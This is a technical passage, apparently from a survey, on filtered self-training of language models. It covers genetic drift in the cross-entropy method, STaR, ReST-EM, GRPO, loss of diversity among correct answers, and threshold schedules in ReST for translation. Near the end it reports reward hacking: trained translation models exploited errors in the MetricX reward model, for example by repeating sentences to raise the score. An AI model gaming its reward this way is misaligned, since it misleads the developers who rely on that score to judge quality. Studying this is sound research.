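The search can also fail because the population is finite. In the ten-bit run, four of the ten probabilities had already reached 0 or 1 after round one, based on five elite strings. All four were correct, but if one had been wrong, every later sample would have had the wrong bit at that position, and the search could never have found the hidden string. If each elite string has a one-in-four chance of having the wrong bit at some position, all five will have it there about once in a thousand runs. The risk is greater for longer strings because they have more positions where this can happen.

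Probabilities can get stuck at 0 or 1 even when the scores contain no information. Suppose all samples score the same, and M of them survive by chance. The share of 1s at a position, f, is then as likely to rise as to fall. These random changes, called genetic drift, accumulate until f reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. On average, f(1 − f) shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per round, so with 50 kept samples it halves about every 34 rounds. *SN-EDA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for the expected variance of a Gaussian distribution when all candidates have equal scores.

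Genetic drift affects both filters. Once every output passes a fixed threshold, the developer still refits the model to a finite random sample of its own output, so the model produces fewer and fewer different outputs while continuing to pass every time. The success-conditioned distribution is therefore a fixed point only with unlimited samples.

A search needs more samples when partial success gives it less guidance. According to work by Jonathan Shapiro, reviewed in *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms*, the population must grow at least in proportion to √n to avoid genetic drift when the score is the number of 1s in a string of n bits. When only one string scores above the rest, the necessary population grows exponentially with n, because nothing counteracts the drift, which usually fixes each bit at 0 or 1 before the search finds that string.

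One remedy is to keep every probability between 1/n and 1 − 1/n, so that no bit value disappears. Another is smoothing, which moves the parameters only part of the way to the new fit:

new parameters = α · (fit to the elite set) + (1 − α) · (old parameters).

De Boer and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.4 and 0.9. But smoothing with a constant α doesn't remove the risk. According to the survey, Wu and Kolonko found that a generalized cross-entropy method could still stagnate at poor solutions because of genetic drift. When the update rule changed over time, they proved that the method converges to a set of solutions that may include the best ones.

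### Refitting a bell curve

This example isolates the effect of an inexact fit by again assuming unlimited samples. Each output is a single number that is also its reward, and the starting model π₀ is a standard normal distribution. After each round, the developer fits a new normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the kept numbers. The kept numbers have a sharp edge at the cut-off and a long tail above it, while the fitted curve is symmetric and has a much shorter upper tail.

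Zhang and colleagues give the formulas for top-fraction selection. Let z be the cut-off in standard deviations above the current mean, and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve there. One round moves the mean up by

λ = φ(z) / q

standard deviations and multiplies the variance by

v = 1 + zλ − λ².

For q = 0.2, z is 0.84, λ is 1.40 and v is 0.219. The standard deviation therefore shrinks to √v, or 0.47, of its previous value. The refitted distribution is again normal, so the next round repeats the same step on a smaller scale. The steps are 1.40, then 1.40 × 0.47, then 1.40 × 0.47², and they add up to

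λ / (1 − √v) ≈ 2.6

initial standard deviations. The mean never gets past that point, although higher rewards exist and π₀ could produce them. The table gives means, with standard deviations in parentheses for the refitted curves.

| Round | Top 20%, exact fit | Top 20%, normal refit | Threshold 1.0, exact fit | Threshold 1.0, normal refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 (0.47) | 1.53 | 1.53 (0.45) |
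| 2 | 2.15 | 2.05 (0.22) | 1.53 | 1.63 (0.37) |
| 3 | 2.74 | 2.36 (0.10) | 1.53 | 1.66 (0.33) |
| 4 | 3.23 | 2.50 (0.05) | 1.53 | 1.68 (0.31) |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.63 (0.0005) | 1.53 | 1.72 (0.27) |

With the exact fit, the top-fraction filter passes 2.63 in round three and continues. With the normal refit, it still discards four-fifths of the samples every round, but the samples become nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues checked the prediction for a filter that keeps the top 35%. The formula gives a limit of 2.28 initial standard deviations, and a run with 100,000 samples per round stopped at 2.26.

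Training with a stricter filter makes more progress before it stalls. The limit is about 3.9 when keeping the top 1% of samples, compared with 2.0 when keeping the top half. If the fit is exact, however, more rounds can always make up for a lenient filter.

Users of these algorithms can delay or prevent the stall in several ways. They can multiply the variance by a constant after each refit, but for the top-20% filter the constant must be at least 4.6, and that much added spread slows the search near an optimum. Zhang and colleagues sampled from a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail in the direction of recent movement. For the top-35% filter, this raised the share of variance that remains after a round from 29% to 53% and the limit from 2.28 to 4.12. Miller and colleagues updated only the means in the first half of their rounds, because their fitted curves could lose all their spread in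 some directions. Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, stresses that the initial spread must cover the region of interest, and combines several bell curves so the search can explore more than one promising area.

A search can also stall while its samples still vary. *Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) describes an agent that decides after each step whether to continue, always with the same probability. Its reward is the number of steps, and the procedure rejects attempts that exceed a maximum length. Suppose the maximum is two and the elite fraction is small enough to contain only two-step attempts. The refit ignores the rejections and sets the probability of continuing to one half. Only a third of valid attempts then have two steps, but the next elite set again contains only those, so the refit gives one half again. The average length stays at 4/3, while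 the best setting would reach 3/2. The search does find the best setting in this example if the refit accounts for the rejections.

With a fixed threshold, the normal refit has the opposite effect and keeps the model moving when it should stop. After round one at a threshold of 1.0, the kept numbers have a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.45, and the normal curve fitted to them puts about 12% of its probability below 1.0. Round two cuts that part off, which raises the mean to 1.63, and the new curve puts 4.5% of its probability below the threshold. The mean rises by less each round and approaches a limit of about 1.8. The filter weights all passing numbers equally, but the mean still rises because each refit produces more numbers below the threshold, which the filter then removes.

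The weights in the rare-event version would prevent this drift. In every round, they would give the numbers above 1.0 the same proportions as under π₀, so each refit would return a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Without weights, a fixed-threshold loop stays where it is only to the extent that the refitted model reproduces the kept samples.

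## Keeping only correct answers: STaR and ReST-EM

A filter that keeps only correct answers is the closest practical match to an idealized fixed threshold. In the idealized case, one round is enough. Models trained with STaR and ReST-EM, two well-known methods of this kind, usually benefited from several rounds, though the gains shrank and sometimes reversed.

### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write out its reasoning before answering. In each round, the model writes one chain of reasoning and one answer per question, guided by a few worked examples in the prompt. The researchers keep the attempts that end in the known answer, fine-tune the original GPT-J on them, and use the resulting model for the next round. They stop when accuracy levels off.

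STaR uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model gets a single attempt at each question. A question it answers incorrectly adds nothing to the training set. To make use of these questions, STaR adds a step called rationalization, which puts the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, has the model generate reasoning that leads to it, and then trains the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This goes beyond filtering, because the hint can produce reasoning that the model would almost never write without it.

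On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone. Filtering raised this to 68.8%, and adding rationalization raised it to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, filtering raised accuracy from 3.1% to 10.1% but took 36 rounds.

### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues dropped rationalization and replaced greedy decoding with random sampling, which gives many attempts per problem. They tested ReST-EM with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics (MATH) and on the introductory problems of a programming benchmark (APPS).

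| | MATH | APPS (introductory) |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Final answer matches | Program passes the test cases |
| Training problems | 7,500 | 2,342 |
| Samples per problem in each round | 32 | 64 |
| Most solutions kept per problem | 10 | 10 |
| Gain in test accuracy, smaller model | 5.94 points | 5.6 points |
| Gain in test accuracy, PaLM 2-L | 6.34 points | 6.4 points |
| After round one | Small further gains | Accuracy fell in round two |

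A round on MATH therefore starts with 240,000 attempts. The cap of 10 limits the weight of easy problems. A problem that the model solved on all 32 attempts counts 10 times as much as one it solved once, instead of 32 times as much. Each round starts fine-tuning again from the base model and stops when the reward on a separate validation set no longer improves.

ReST-EM has no threshold to tune because every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same solutions. The earlier method, ReST, instead raises its threshold in steps.

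On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41% after round two and 41.9% after round three, but most of the improvement came in round one. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising linearly while test accuracy flattened. On APPS, round two lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate programming test. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

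The ReST-EM team also tested whether a bigger first round could replace the later ones. Collecting three times as many solutions per problem from the base model and training once gave 40.3% on MATH, lower than rounds two and three. The margin is small, and the team did not repeat its runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, which the team said might be due to variance in fine-tuning.

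### Why several rounds help

In practice, the number of samples per problem is limited, and hard problems yield few correct solutions. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 attempts have only a 28% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Tripling the attempts raises this to 62%. If training on other problems lifts the success rate to 5%, 32 new attempts have an 81% chance. In the MATH experiments, the model found correct solutions to about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems, so about a third of the training set contributed no training examples.

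The 5% in this example depends on generalization between problems. The idealized case leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model answers every prompt with the same weights. Zelikman and colleagues saw the effect when they taught GPT-J to add. At the start, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Without rationalization, it did poorly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. As it improved, the filter began to receive correct answers to problems that had produced almost none before. On CommonsenseQA, too, the training set grew until it covered 69.7% of the questions.

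Later rounds can also help when fine-tuning only partly fits the kept samples, but this depends on which checkpoint each round starts from. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and fine-tuning moves it 60% of the way from its starting distribution to that of the kept samples. If each round continues from the last checkpoint, the failure rate falls from 80% to 32%, then 13%, then 5%. If each round restarts from the base model, as in STaR and ReST-EM, the failure rate falls to 32% and stays there, because the correct samples have the same distribution every time. In this simplified example, methods that restart gain from later rounds only through better training data, such as solutions to new problems.

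STaR also increases the number of training steps by 20% each round, from 40 in the first round to 7,912 in round 30 on GSM8K. Some of the improvement in later rounds may therefore come from longer training.

### What the filter leaves free

A correctness filter sets a target for the total probability of correct answers, but not for how the model divides that probability among them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives many. When the loop samples at the model's own probabilities, every distribution over correct answers is a fixed point. The first idealized round reaches one of these fixed points, the success-conditioned distribution.

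*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this loss of variety from the narrowing that any successful training causes. Successful training moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones. Collapse occurs when the model concentrates on far fewer of the distinct correct solutions it used to give.

A convenient measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ:

D = 1 − Σ q_c²,

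where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If the model exactly fits M correct samples, genetic drift shrinks D as it does in the cross-entropy method, by an average factor of 1 − 1/M per round. The cap in ReST-EM makes M at most 10. At M = 10, three rounds would remove 27% of D. On a hard problem with one correct sample, D would fall to zero at once. Real fine-tuning is gentler, since the model doesn't memorize each problem separately.

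Fine-tuning does protect the answers in the training set. In one of Dymetman's examples, a base model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Conditioned on success, these probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Model A is correct 93% of the time and keeps these proportions. Model B is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of its outputs. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning favors A because the conditioned distribution diverges from A by 0.07 nats and from B by 0.91.

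Reinforcement learning on the reward alone favors B, which is correct more often. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model. In this example, A then scores higher only if β is above about 0.064. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the conditioned distribution, lowering β pushes the model toward a few correct answers.

Fine-tuning protects A for only one round. The next round's target is the new model's correct output, so an answer that has dropped out of that output no longer counts toward the loss. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) shows the same problem in reinforcement learning on checked answers. As a correct solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a batch and its expected effect on the weights approach zero.

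Researchers disagree about whether correct-only training merely lets variety drift or actively destroys it. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model STaR as a continuous process in which the log of the ratio between two correct answers, a and b, changes at the rate

(p_a − p_b) / ρ,

where p_a and p_b are their probabilities and ρ is the total probability of correct answers. A small early lead then grows until one answer takes over. Exact refitting has no such force, because it preserves the ratio between any two correct answers.

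Stopping training early can produce some of the force that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe. Suppose a model has an adjustable score for each answer and gives correct answer a 30% of the time, correct answer b 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Among the kept samples, 75% are a and 25% are b. The first gradient step raises each answer's score in proportion to the gap between its share of the kept samples and its current probability. The gap is 0.45 for a and 0.15 for b, so a becomes more than three times as likely as b. Training to completion on the same samples would restore the ratio of 3 to 1. If the developer instead stops early and draws new samples from that checkpoint to continue training, the next round starts from the larger ratio. Unlike the force in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equation, this effect weakens as ρ approaches 1.

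### Sampling at a temperature of 0.7

The sampling settings can narrow the model even when the fit is exact and samples are unlimited. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling at temperature T divides the model's token scores by T before the softmax, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, here 1.43, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes likely tokens more likely.

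If the model fits these samples exactly, the sharper distribution becomes its new distribution at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.7 then sharpens it again. After t rounds, the exponent on the original probabilities is (1/0.7)^t, which is 1.43, 2.04 and 2.92 for the first three rounds. The table shows two correct answers that differ in one token and start at a ratio of 3 to 1. The last column shows drift alone, with 10 kept samples per round and a temperature of 1.

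| Round | Exponent | Share of the common answer | D at temperature 0.7 | Average D from drift alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 83% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 96% | 0.08 | 0.27 |

In this example the temperature removes far more variety than drift does. Restarting from the base model would not help if the fit were exact, because the training samples are already sharpened. The exponents are only roughly right for longer answers, because the softmax rescales the probabilities separately at each token.

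A temperature below 1 also changes which distributions are fixed points. A round of training leaves the model unchanged only if the model gives one correct answer or several with exactly equal probability, and any small imbalance between the answers grows. STaR uses greedy decoding, which is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, so an exact fit to its samples would leave one answer for each solved question after a single round.

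Zelikman and colleagues also tried raising the temperature to values such as 0.5 and 0.7 as an alternative to rationalization. This produced worse models because more attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Accuracy compared with GRPO

Many developers now train reasoning models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that uses wrong answers as well as correct ones. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

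In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with RAFT on mathematics problems. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring answers to each prompt, which with a pass-or-fail reward means keeping the correct ones. They drew four answers to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for the samples coming from slightly older weights and limits the size of each update. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

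| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on correct answers alone thus gives most of the gain. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came as the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, settled at a low level. On the LLaMA model, changing the update limits to keep entropy higher improved RAFT++ late in training. This supports the team's view that the loss of variety caused the slowdown.

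Their other experiments suggest that GRPO's advantage over simpler reinforcement learning comes mostly from ignoring prompts the model never answered correctly. When a basic algorithm skipped prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong, it scored 56.4% and 28.5%, about the same as GRPO.

### Several attempts per problem

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems at all. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem with success rate P,

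pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the formula depends only on P. A model that repeats one correct solution to a problem therefore has the same pass@k on it as a model that produces twenty different ones, if P is the same for both.

Lost variety lowers pass@k when an approach that works on some problems replaces approaches needed on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 30% of samples, and the trained model solves one in 90% of samples and never solves the other. Training raises average accuracy from 30% to 45% but lowers pass@16 from 99.7% to 50%.

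Zhu, Xia and colleagues found this pattern in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its incorrect ones, by making them less likely. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | k = 256 |
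|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

On MATH, correct-only training fell behind the untrained model from k = 4 onward. This is the strongest evidence here, because the gap on AIME 2025 at k = 256 is only one problem out of 30. Correct-only training also caused the fastest drop in entropy. Zhu and colleagues explain that each update raises the score of the sampled token and lowers all the others, including tokens that lead to other correct answers. When they trained on both correct and incorrect answers but gave the correct ones a tenth of the weight, the model scored 76.6% at k = 1 and 96.7% at k = 256.

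Later tests confirm that training only on correct answers reduces entropy, but not that training only on incorrect answers works well. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models. Correct-only training quickly lowered entropy and shortened answers. It improved a mathematics model's training reward, though less than training on both kinds of answer. It harmed a model already trained to reason, and the third model learned to guess answers without reasoning step by step. Incorrect-only training did no better overall, and one model eventually produced garbled text. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that entropy fell most when training excluded tokens with negative advantages.

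ReST-EM did not show the same harm. PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k after ReST-EM than before at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, although the gap was usually largest at k = 1. Its accuracy on MATH, using a majority vote over 64 samples per question, was 44.02% before ReST-EM and 48.82% after. ReST-EM ran for a few rounds and restarted training from the base model each time, while the later experiments made many small updates to the same weights. That may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models.

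Other self-training loops have done worse. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (2025), the baseline methods collapsed in the first or second of three rounds of self-training on mathematics. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that a single model's responses became significantly less varied over repeated rounds on MATH.

Directly measuring variety among correct answers requires problems with several known solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark where the checker also identifies which solution the model found, such as which valid coloring of a graph. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and two related methods on five kinds of task, and D fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. On programming tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward. These methods also train on wrong answers, so doing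 this does not by itself preserve variety among correct ones.

The team then stored one example of each distinct correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally, no matter how rarely the model still produced them. On average across the five kinds of task, this gave higher accuracy and higher D than eight other training methods.

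## ReST: fixed thresholds raised on a schedule

When rewards are graded instead of pass-or-fail, a developer has to pick a threshold and decide whether to change it as the model improves. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) raise the threshold in steps in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. They developed ReST at Google and tested it on machine translation. Its thresholds are absolute, but the lowest one depends on the current model's average reward, so the method falls between a fixed-threshold filter and a rank-based one.

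### Grow and Improve

Each round of ReST has one Grow step followed by several Improve steps. In Grow, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence. The developer adds them to the original human translations and scores the whole dataset with a reward model. In Improve, the developer keeps the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tunes the model on them. Each later Improve step uses the same scored dataset with a higher threshold. The model from the last Improve step writes the translations for the next round's Grow step.

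Rewards range from 0 to 1, and ReST takes its thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99. A threshold of 0 keeps the full dataset. Runs with fewer steps skipped the lowest thresholds. Each increase leaves better but fewer translations, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Each Improve step therefore continues training the previous step's model at a lower learning rate.

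In the idealized case, only the highest threshold in a schedule affects the final model. The intermediate steps don't reduce the number of samples needed either, because the model draws no new samples between them. In practice, they let ReST use each dataset for several training steps, which helps because sampling takes a lot of compute, and they let the model learn from large subsets before small ones.

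Gulcehre and colleagues included the human translations to keep the model from diverging, but these slightly change where the loop ends up. With a fixed threshold, an exact fit and human data in every round, the model would drift slowly toward the human translations that pass the filter. In the experiment with 100 samples per source sentence, human translations made up about 1% of the data, so each round would replace at most about 1% of the model's distribution.

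Singh and colleagues left human answers out of ReST-EM because they may be unavailable or may not be the best ones to learn from. They also restarted training from the base model instead of continuing from the last model, as ReST does. Restarting gave similar results on the training task and much better results on other tasks.

### A threshold above the mean

After each Grow step, the first threshold must exceed the mean reward of the new dataset. Every kept translation then scores above that mean, so a model that fits them exactly has a higher mean reward than before. Any threshold that discards some of the lowest scores would also raise the mean, but one fixed at 0.7 discards nothing once every sample passes it. A threshold above the mean always discards something, because some samples always score at or below the mean.

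A loop that set its threshold by this rule alone would behave much like a top-fraction filter. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold in each round equals the current mean. If each new model fits the kept samples exactly, round one keeps 50% of the samples and raises the mean to 0.80. Round two keeps 42% and raises it to 1.37, and round three keeps 40% and raises it to 1.83. The loop would go on discarding more than half of its samples for many rounds, even though the rule doesn't specify a fraction to keep.

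ReST's list of thresholds limits this. Suppose instead that rewards start evenly spread between 0.3 and 1. After the Improve step at 0.99, an exactly fitted model would produce only translations that score between 0.99 and 1, with a mean of 0.995. No threshold on the list is higher than that, so the loop would end after one round with the same model that a fixed threshold of 0.99 would produce.

In the experiments, the model remained far from this point. In one experiment, after one Grow step and four Improve steps, the mean reward on validation sentences was 0.778, although the last step had used only translations that scored above 0.95 or 0.99. The next dataset would therefore contain many translations to discard. If its mean were also about 0.78, the rule would exclude a threshold of 0.7, leaving 0.8 as the lowest available.

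### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues used three datasets with different language pairs. Their reward model, Metric X, scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence, without a human reference translation.

| | IWSLT 2014 | WMT 2020 | Web Domain (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | German to English | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
| Samples per source sentence | 100 | 25 | 1,000 |
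| Dataset after one Grow step | 16 million | 890 million | 3 million |
| Improve steps | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On all three datasets, each additional Improve step raised the average reward on validation sentences. The next table shows the results for IWSLT 2014, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that draws new samples throughout training.

| Training | Average reward |
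|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Training on unfiltered samples added only one point, so most of the gain came from the Improve steps. That point may have come from sampling at a temperature of 0.8.

The second Grow step added 5.3 points on IWSLT 2014 and 0.8 points on Web Domain. With an exact fit, a second round would add nothing unless it used higher thresholds than the first. The gain on IWSLT 2014 is therefore consistent with the first round having learned only part of what its filter selected. But the second round also doubled the number of samples from 16 to 32 million and added more training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from a better model.

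The trained models also still produced translations of very different quality. After three Improve steps, choosing the best of 200 translations for each sentence brought the reward to its maximum of 1. A loop at its fixed point under the top-fraction filter would gain nothing from this search, because all its outputs would have the same reward.

### Percentiles for each source sentence

A single threshold for the whole dataset can leave difficult source sentences with no training data. In an appendix, Gulcehre and colleagues tested two filters that set a separate threshold for each sentence. The first keeps the translations above a given percentile of that sentence's scores, which makes it a top-fraction filter within each prompt. The second sets the threshold between the mean and the highest score for the sentence:

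τ = γ · (highest score) + (1 − γ) · (mean score),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with each Improve step.

The next table applies the three filters to an easy sentence and a hard one, each with five translations.

| Sentence | Scores | Threshold 0.9 | Top 20% | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 | keeps 3 | keeps 1 | keeps 2 (above 0.93) |
| Hard | 0.66, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.32 | keeps 0 | keeps 1 | keeps 1 (above 0.555) |

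The γ filter depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, so it isn't strictly rank-based, but it would still act like a rank-based filter in repeated training. Whenever a sentence's samples differ in score, the threshold is above their mean, so the filter discards at least one of them. With an exact fit and γ = 0.5, the distance between the mean and the best possible score would at least halve each round.

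On IWSLT 2014, the average reward rose with the percentile, but only slightly after the 90th. Overall, the results were similar to those with a global threshold, and the γ filter performed about as well. The number of Improve steps and how the thresholds rose strongly affected the final reward. In these runs, the strictness of the threshold seems to have mattered more than whether it was global or specific to each sentence.

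The flattening could have two causes. With 100 translations per sentence, the 90th percentile leaves ten to train on and the 99th leaves one, so the model has much less data. The reward also has a maximum of 1, so the best translations of an easy sentence may already have nearly equal scores.

On a single dataset, a global threshold is also a percentile filter over all the pooled translations. If 12% of them score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the top 12%. The experiment therefore compared one standard for all sentences with a separate standard for each, and its results provide little evidence about the difference between absolute and relative filters.

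Fixed-threshold and rank-based filters begin to behave differently only when an improved model produces new samples. The appendix reports results for filters of varying strictness, but it does not compare the two types over many rounds of new sampling.

The team also reports that several Improve steps with rising thresholds gave higher rewards than a single step. It describes RAFT as a version of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a cut-off at a fixed quantile of the current samples' rewards.

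### Experiments over several rounds

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare an absolute threshold with a percentile filter over several rounds of fresh sampling. The closest evidence comes from studies that varied the strictness of a single kind of filter.

*B-STaR* describes nine rounds of self-training on mathematics with the model Mistral-7B. The reward adds 1 for a correct final answer to a score between −1 and 1 for the weakest step in the reasoning. Before each round, the method tries different thresholds and sampling temperatures on 600 problems. For each problem, it counts the selected solutions, n, and the distinct correct ones among them, n′, and computes

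min(n′ / n*, 1) · n′ / n,

where n* is the desired number of correct solutions, here six. It then uses the settings with the highest average. The formula favors filters that let through enough correct solutions and few wrong ones.

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 and temperature 1.0 in every round | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Only the threshold chosen each round | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Only the temperature chosen each round | 53.1% | 25.0% |
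| Both chosen each round | 53.8% | 27.8% |
| Threshold −0.1 and temperature 1.1 in every round | 40.4% | 18.2% |

The method chose a threshold of 0 in the first round and −0.1 in the other eight. ReST's schedule moves in the opposite direction, from lenient to strict. The timing may matter, because the settings that the method chose for the final round did much worse when applied from the start (last row of the table).

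*B-STaR* conflicts with ReST less than it appears to, because the two use thresholds for different purposes. In *B-STaR*, a correct answer always has a total reward of at least 0, so lowering the threshold to −0.1 lets every correct solution pass but also admits more wrong ones. ReST's thresholds separate good translations from slightly better ones. Also, most of the gain in *B-STaR* came from changing the temperature, and the comparison did not include a percentile filter.

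*GRAM-R²* (2025) tests how much data to keep per round when a reward model trains on its own labels. The filter ranked examples by the model's confidence. Keeping 500,000 examples gave the best results on two benchmarks, while 300,000 left too little to learn from and 700,000 let in too many uncertain labels. This supports a moderately strict filter, but it does not show whether the cutoff should be a fixed score or a fixed share of the examples.

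### Hard prompts

The two kinds of filter differ most on prompts the model handles badly. Suppose the rewards for translations of a hard sentence follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about one translation in 3.5 million scores 0.9 or more, so 100 samples will almost never include one. Under a fixed threshold of 0.9, the sentence contributes no training examples until training on other sentences has made the model better at translating it.

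A filter that keeps the top 10% for each sentence would keep ten translations with an average reward of about 0.58. These are still poor, but better than what the model usually writes. In the idealized case, the cut-off would pass 0.9 in round seven. Until then, however, the developer trains the model on bad translations. On easy sentences, the same filter discards 90% of the translations even if all of them are good.

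Ranking within each prompt protects hard prompts from being excluded. Ranking over the whole dataset can exclude them just as a threshold does. In Lambert's example of whole-dataset ranking, the model's worst prompt received no training data.

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct-only filter leaves prompts without data. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer about 8,300 medical exam questions ten times each. More than 500 questions, or about 6%, received no correct solution. When the team sorted the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, most of the kept solutions came from the easier groups.

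Ranking the outputs for each prompt would not solve this problem if the reward only records whether the answer is correct. All ten solutions to such a question would tie at zero, so the filter would keep a wrong one at random. With a graded reward, the ranking depends on how well the reward model distinguishes between bad outputs. Gulcehre and colleagues found that their reward model was weak at this. Its scores varied much more among translations that people had rated 3 or lower on a scale from 0 to 6 than among better ones. They suspect that its training data contained mostly good translations. The top-ranked translation of a hard sentence may therefore rank first because of a scoring error.

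Other methods try to make use of failed attempts. Zhong and colleagues look for a point in a wrong solution where the reasoning had already reached the correct answer. They cut off the rest, have the model answer from there, and add the correct results to the training set. They skip questions where no attempt contains such a point.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that repair software. A second language model judges each step of a failed attempt. Training keeps the bad steps as context but teaches the agent to reproduce only the good ones. Training only on successful attempts raised the share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by 2.4%, while also training on the good steps of failed attempts raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

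### Human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues also asked people to judge the translations. Raters saw a source sentence with one translation from the supervised model and one from a ReST model, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored higher on average than the supervised model, but the raters' ranking of the versions differed from the ranking by reward. The reward kept rising with more Grow steps, while human scores were highest after one.

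The additional reward from the second Grow step therefore did not lead to better human ratings. The team thinks the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations move away from the original model's, and that later rounds begin to exploit its errors. For example, repeating a sentence in the translation sometimes increased the reward, regardless of quality. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents further errors in MetricX, the same family of translation metrics, and reports that reinforcement learning exploits them.

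One version of ReST used a different training loss with a KL penalty to limit how much the model changed. Human raters scored it highly, which the team attributes to less overfitting to the reward model. PPO showed signs of similar overfitting in the team's tests. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change.

The team suggests collecting new human ratings between Grow steps to update the reward model. The same threshold would then set a different standard in each round, since a translation that scored 0.92 before the update might score 0.85 after it. A percentile filter would keep the same share of translations after the update, though it might select different ones.

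## Keeping the best of K answers: RAFT, Llama 2 and BOND

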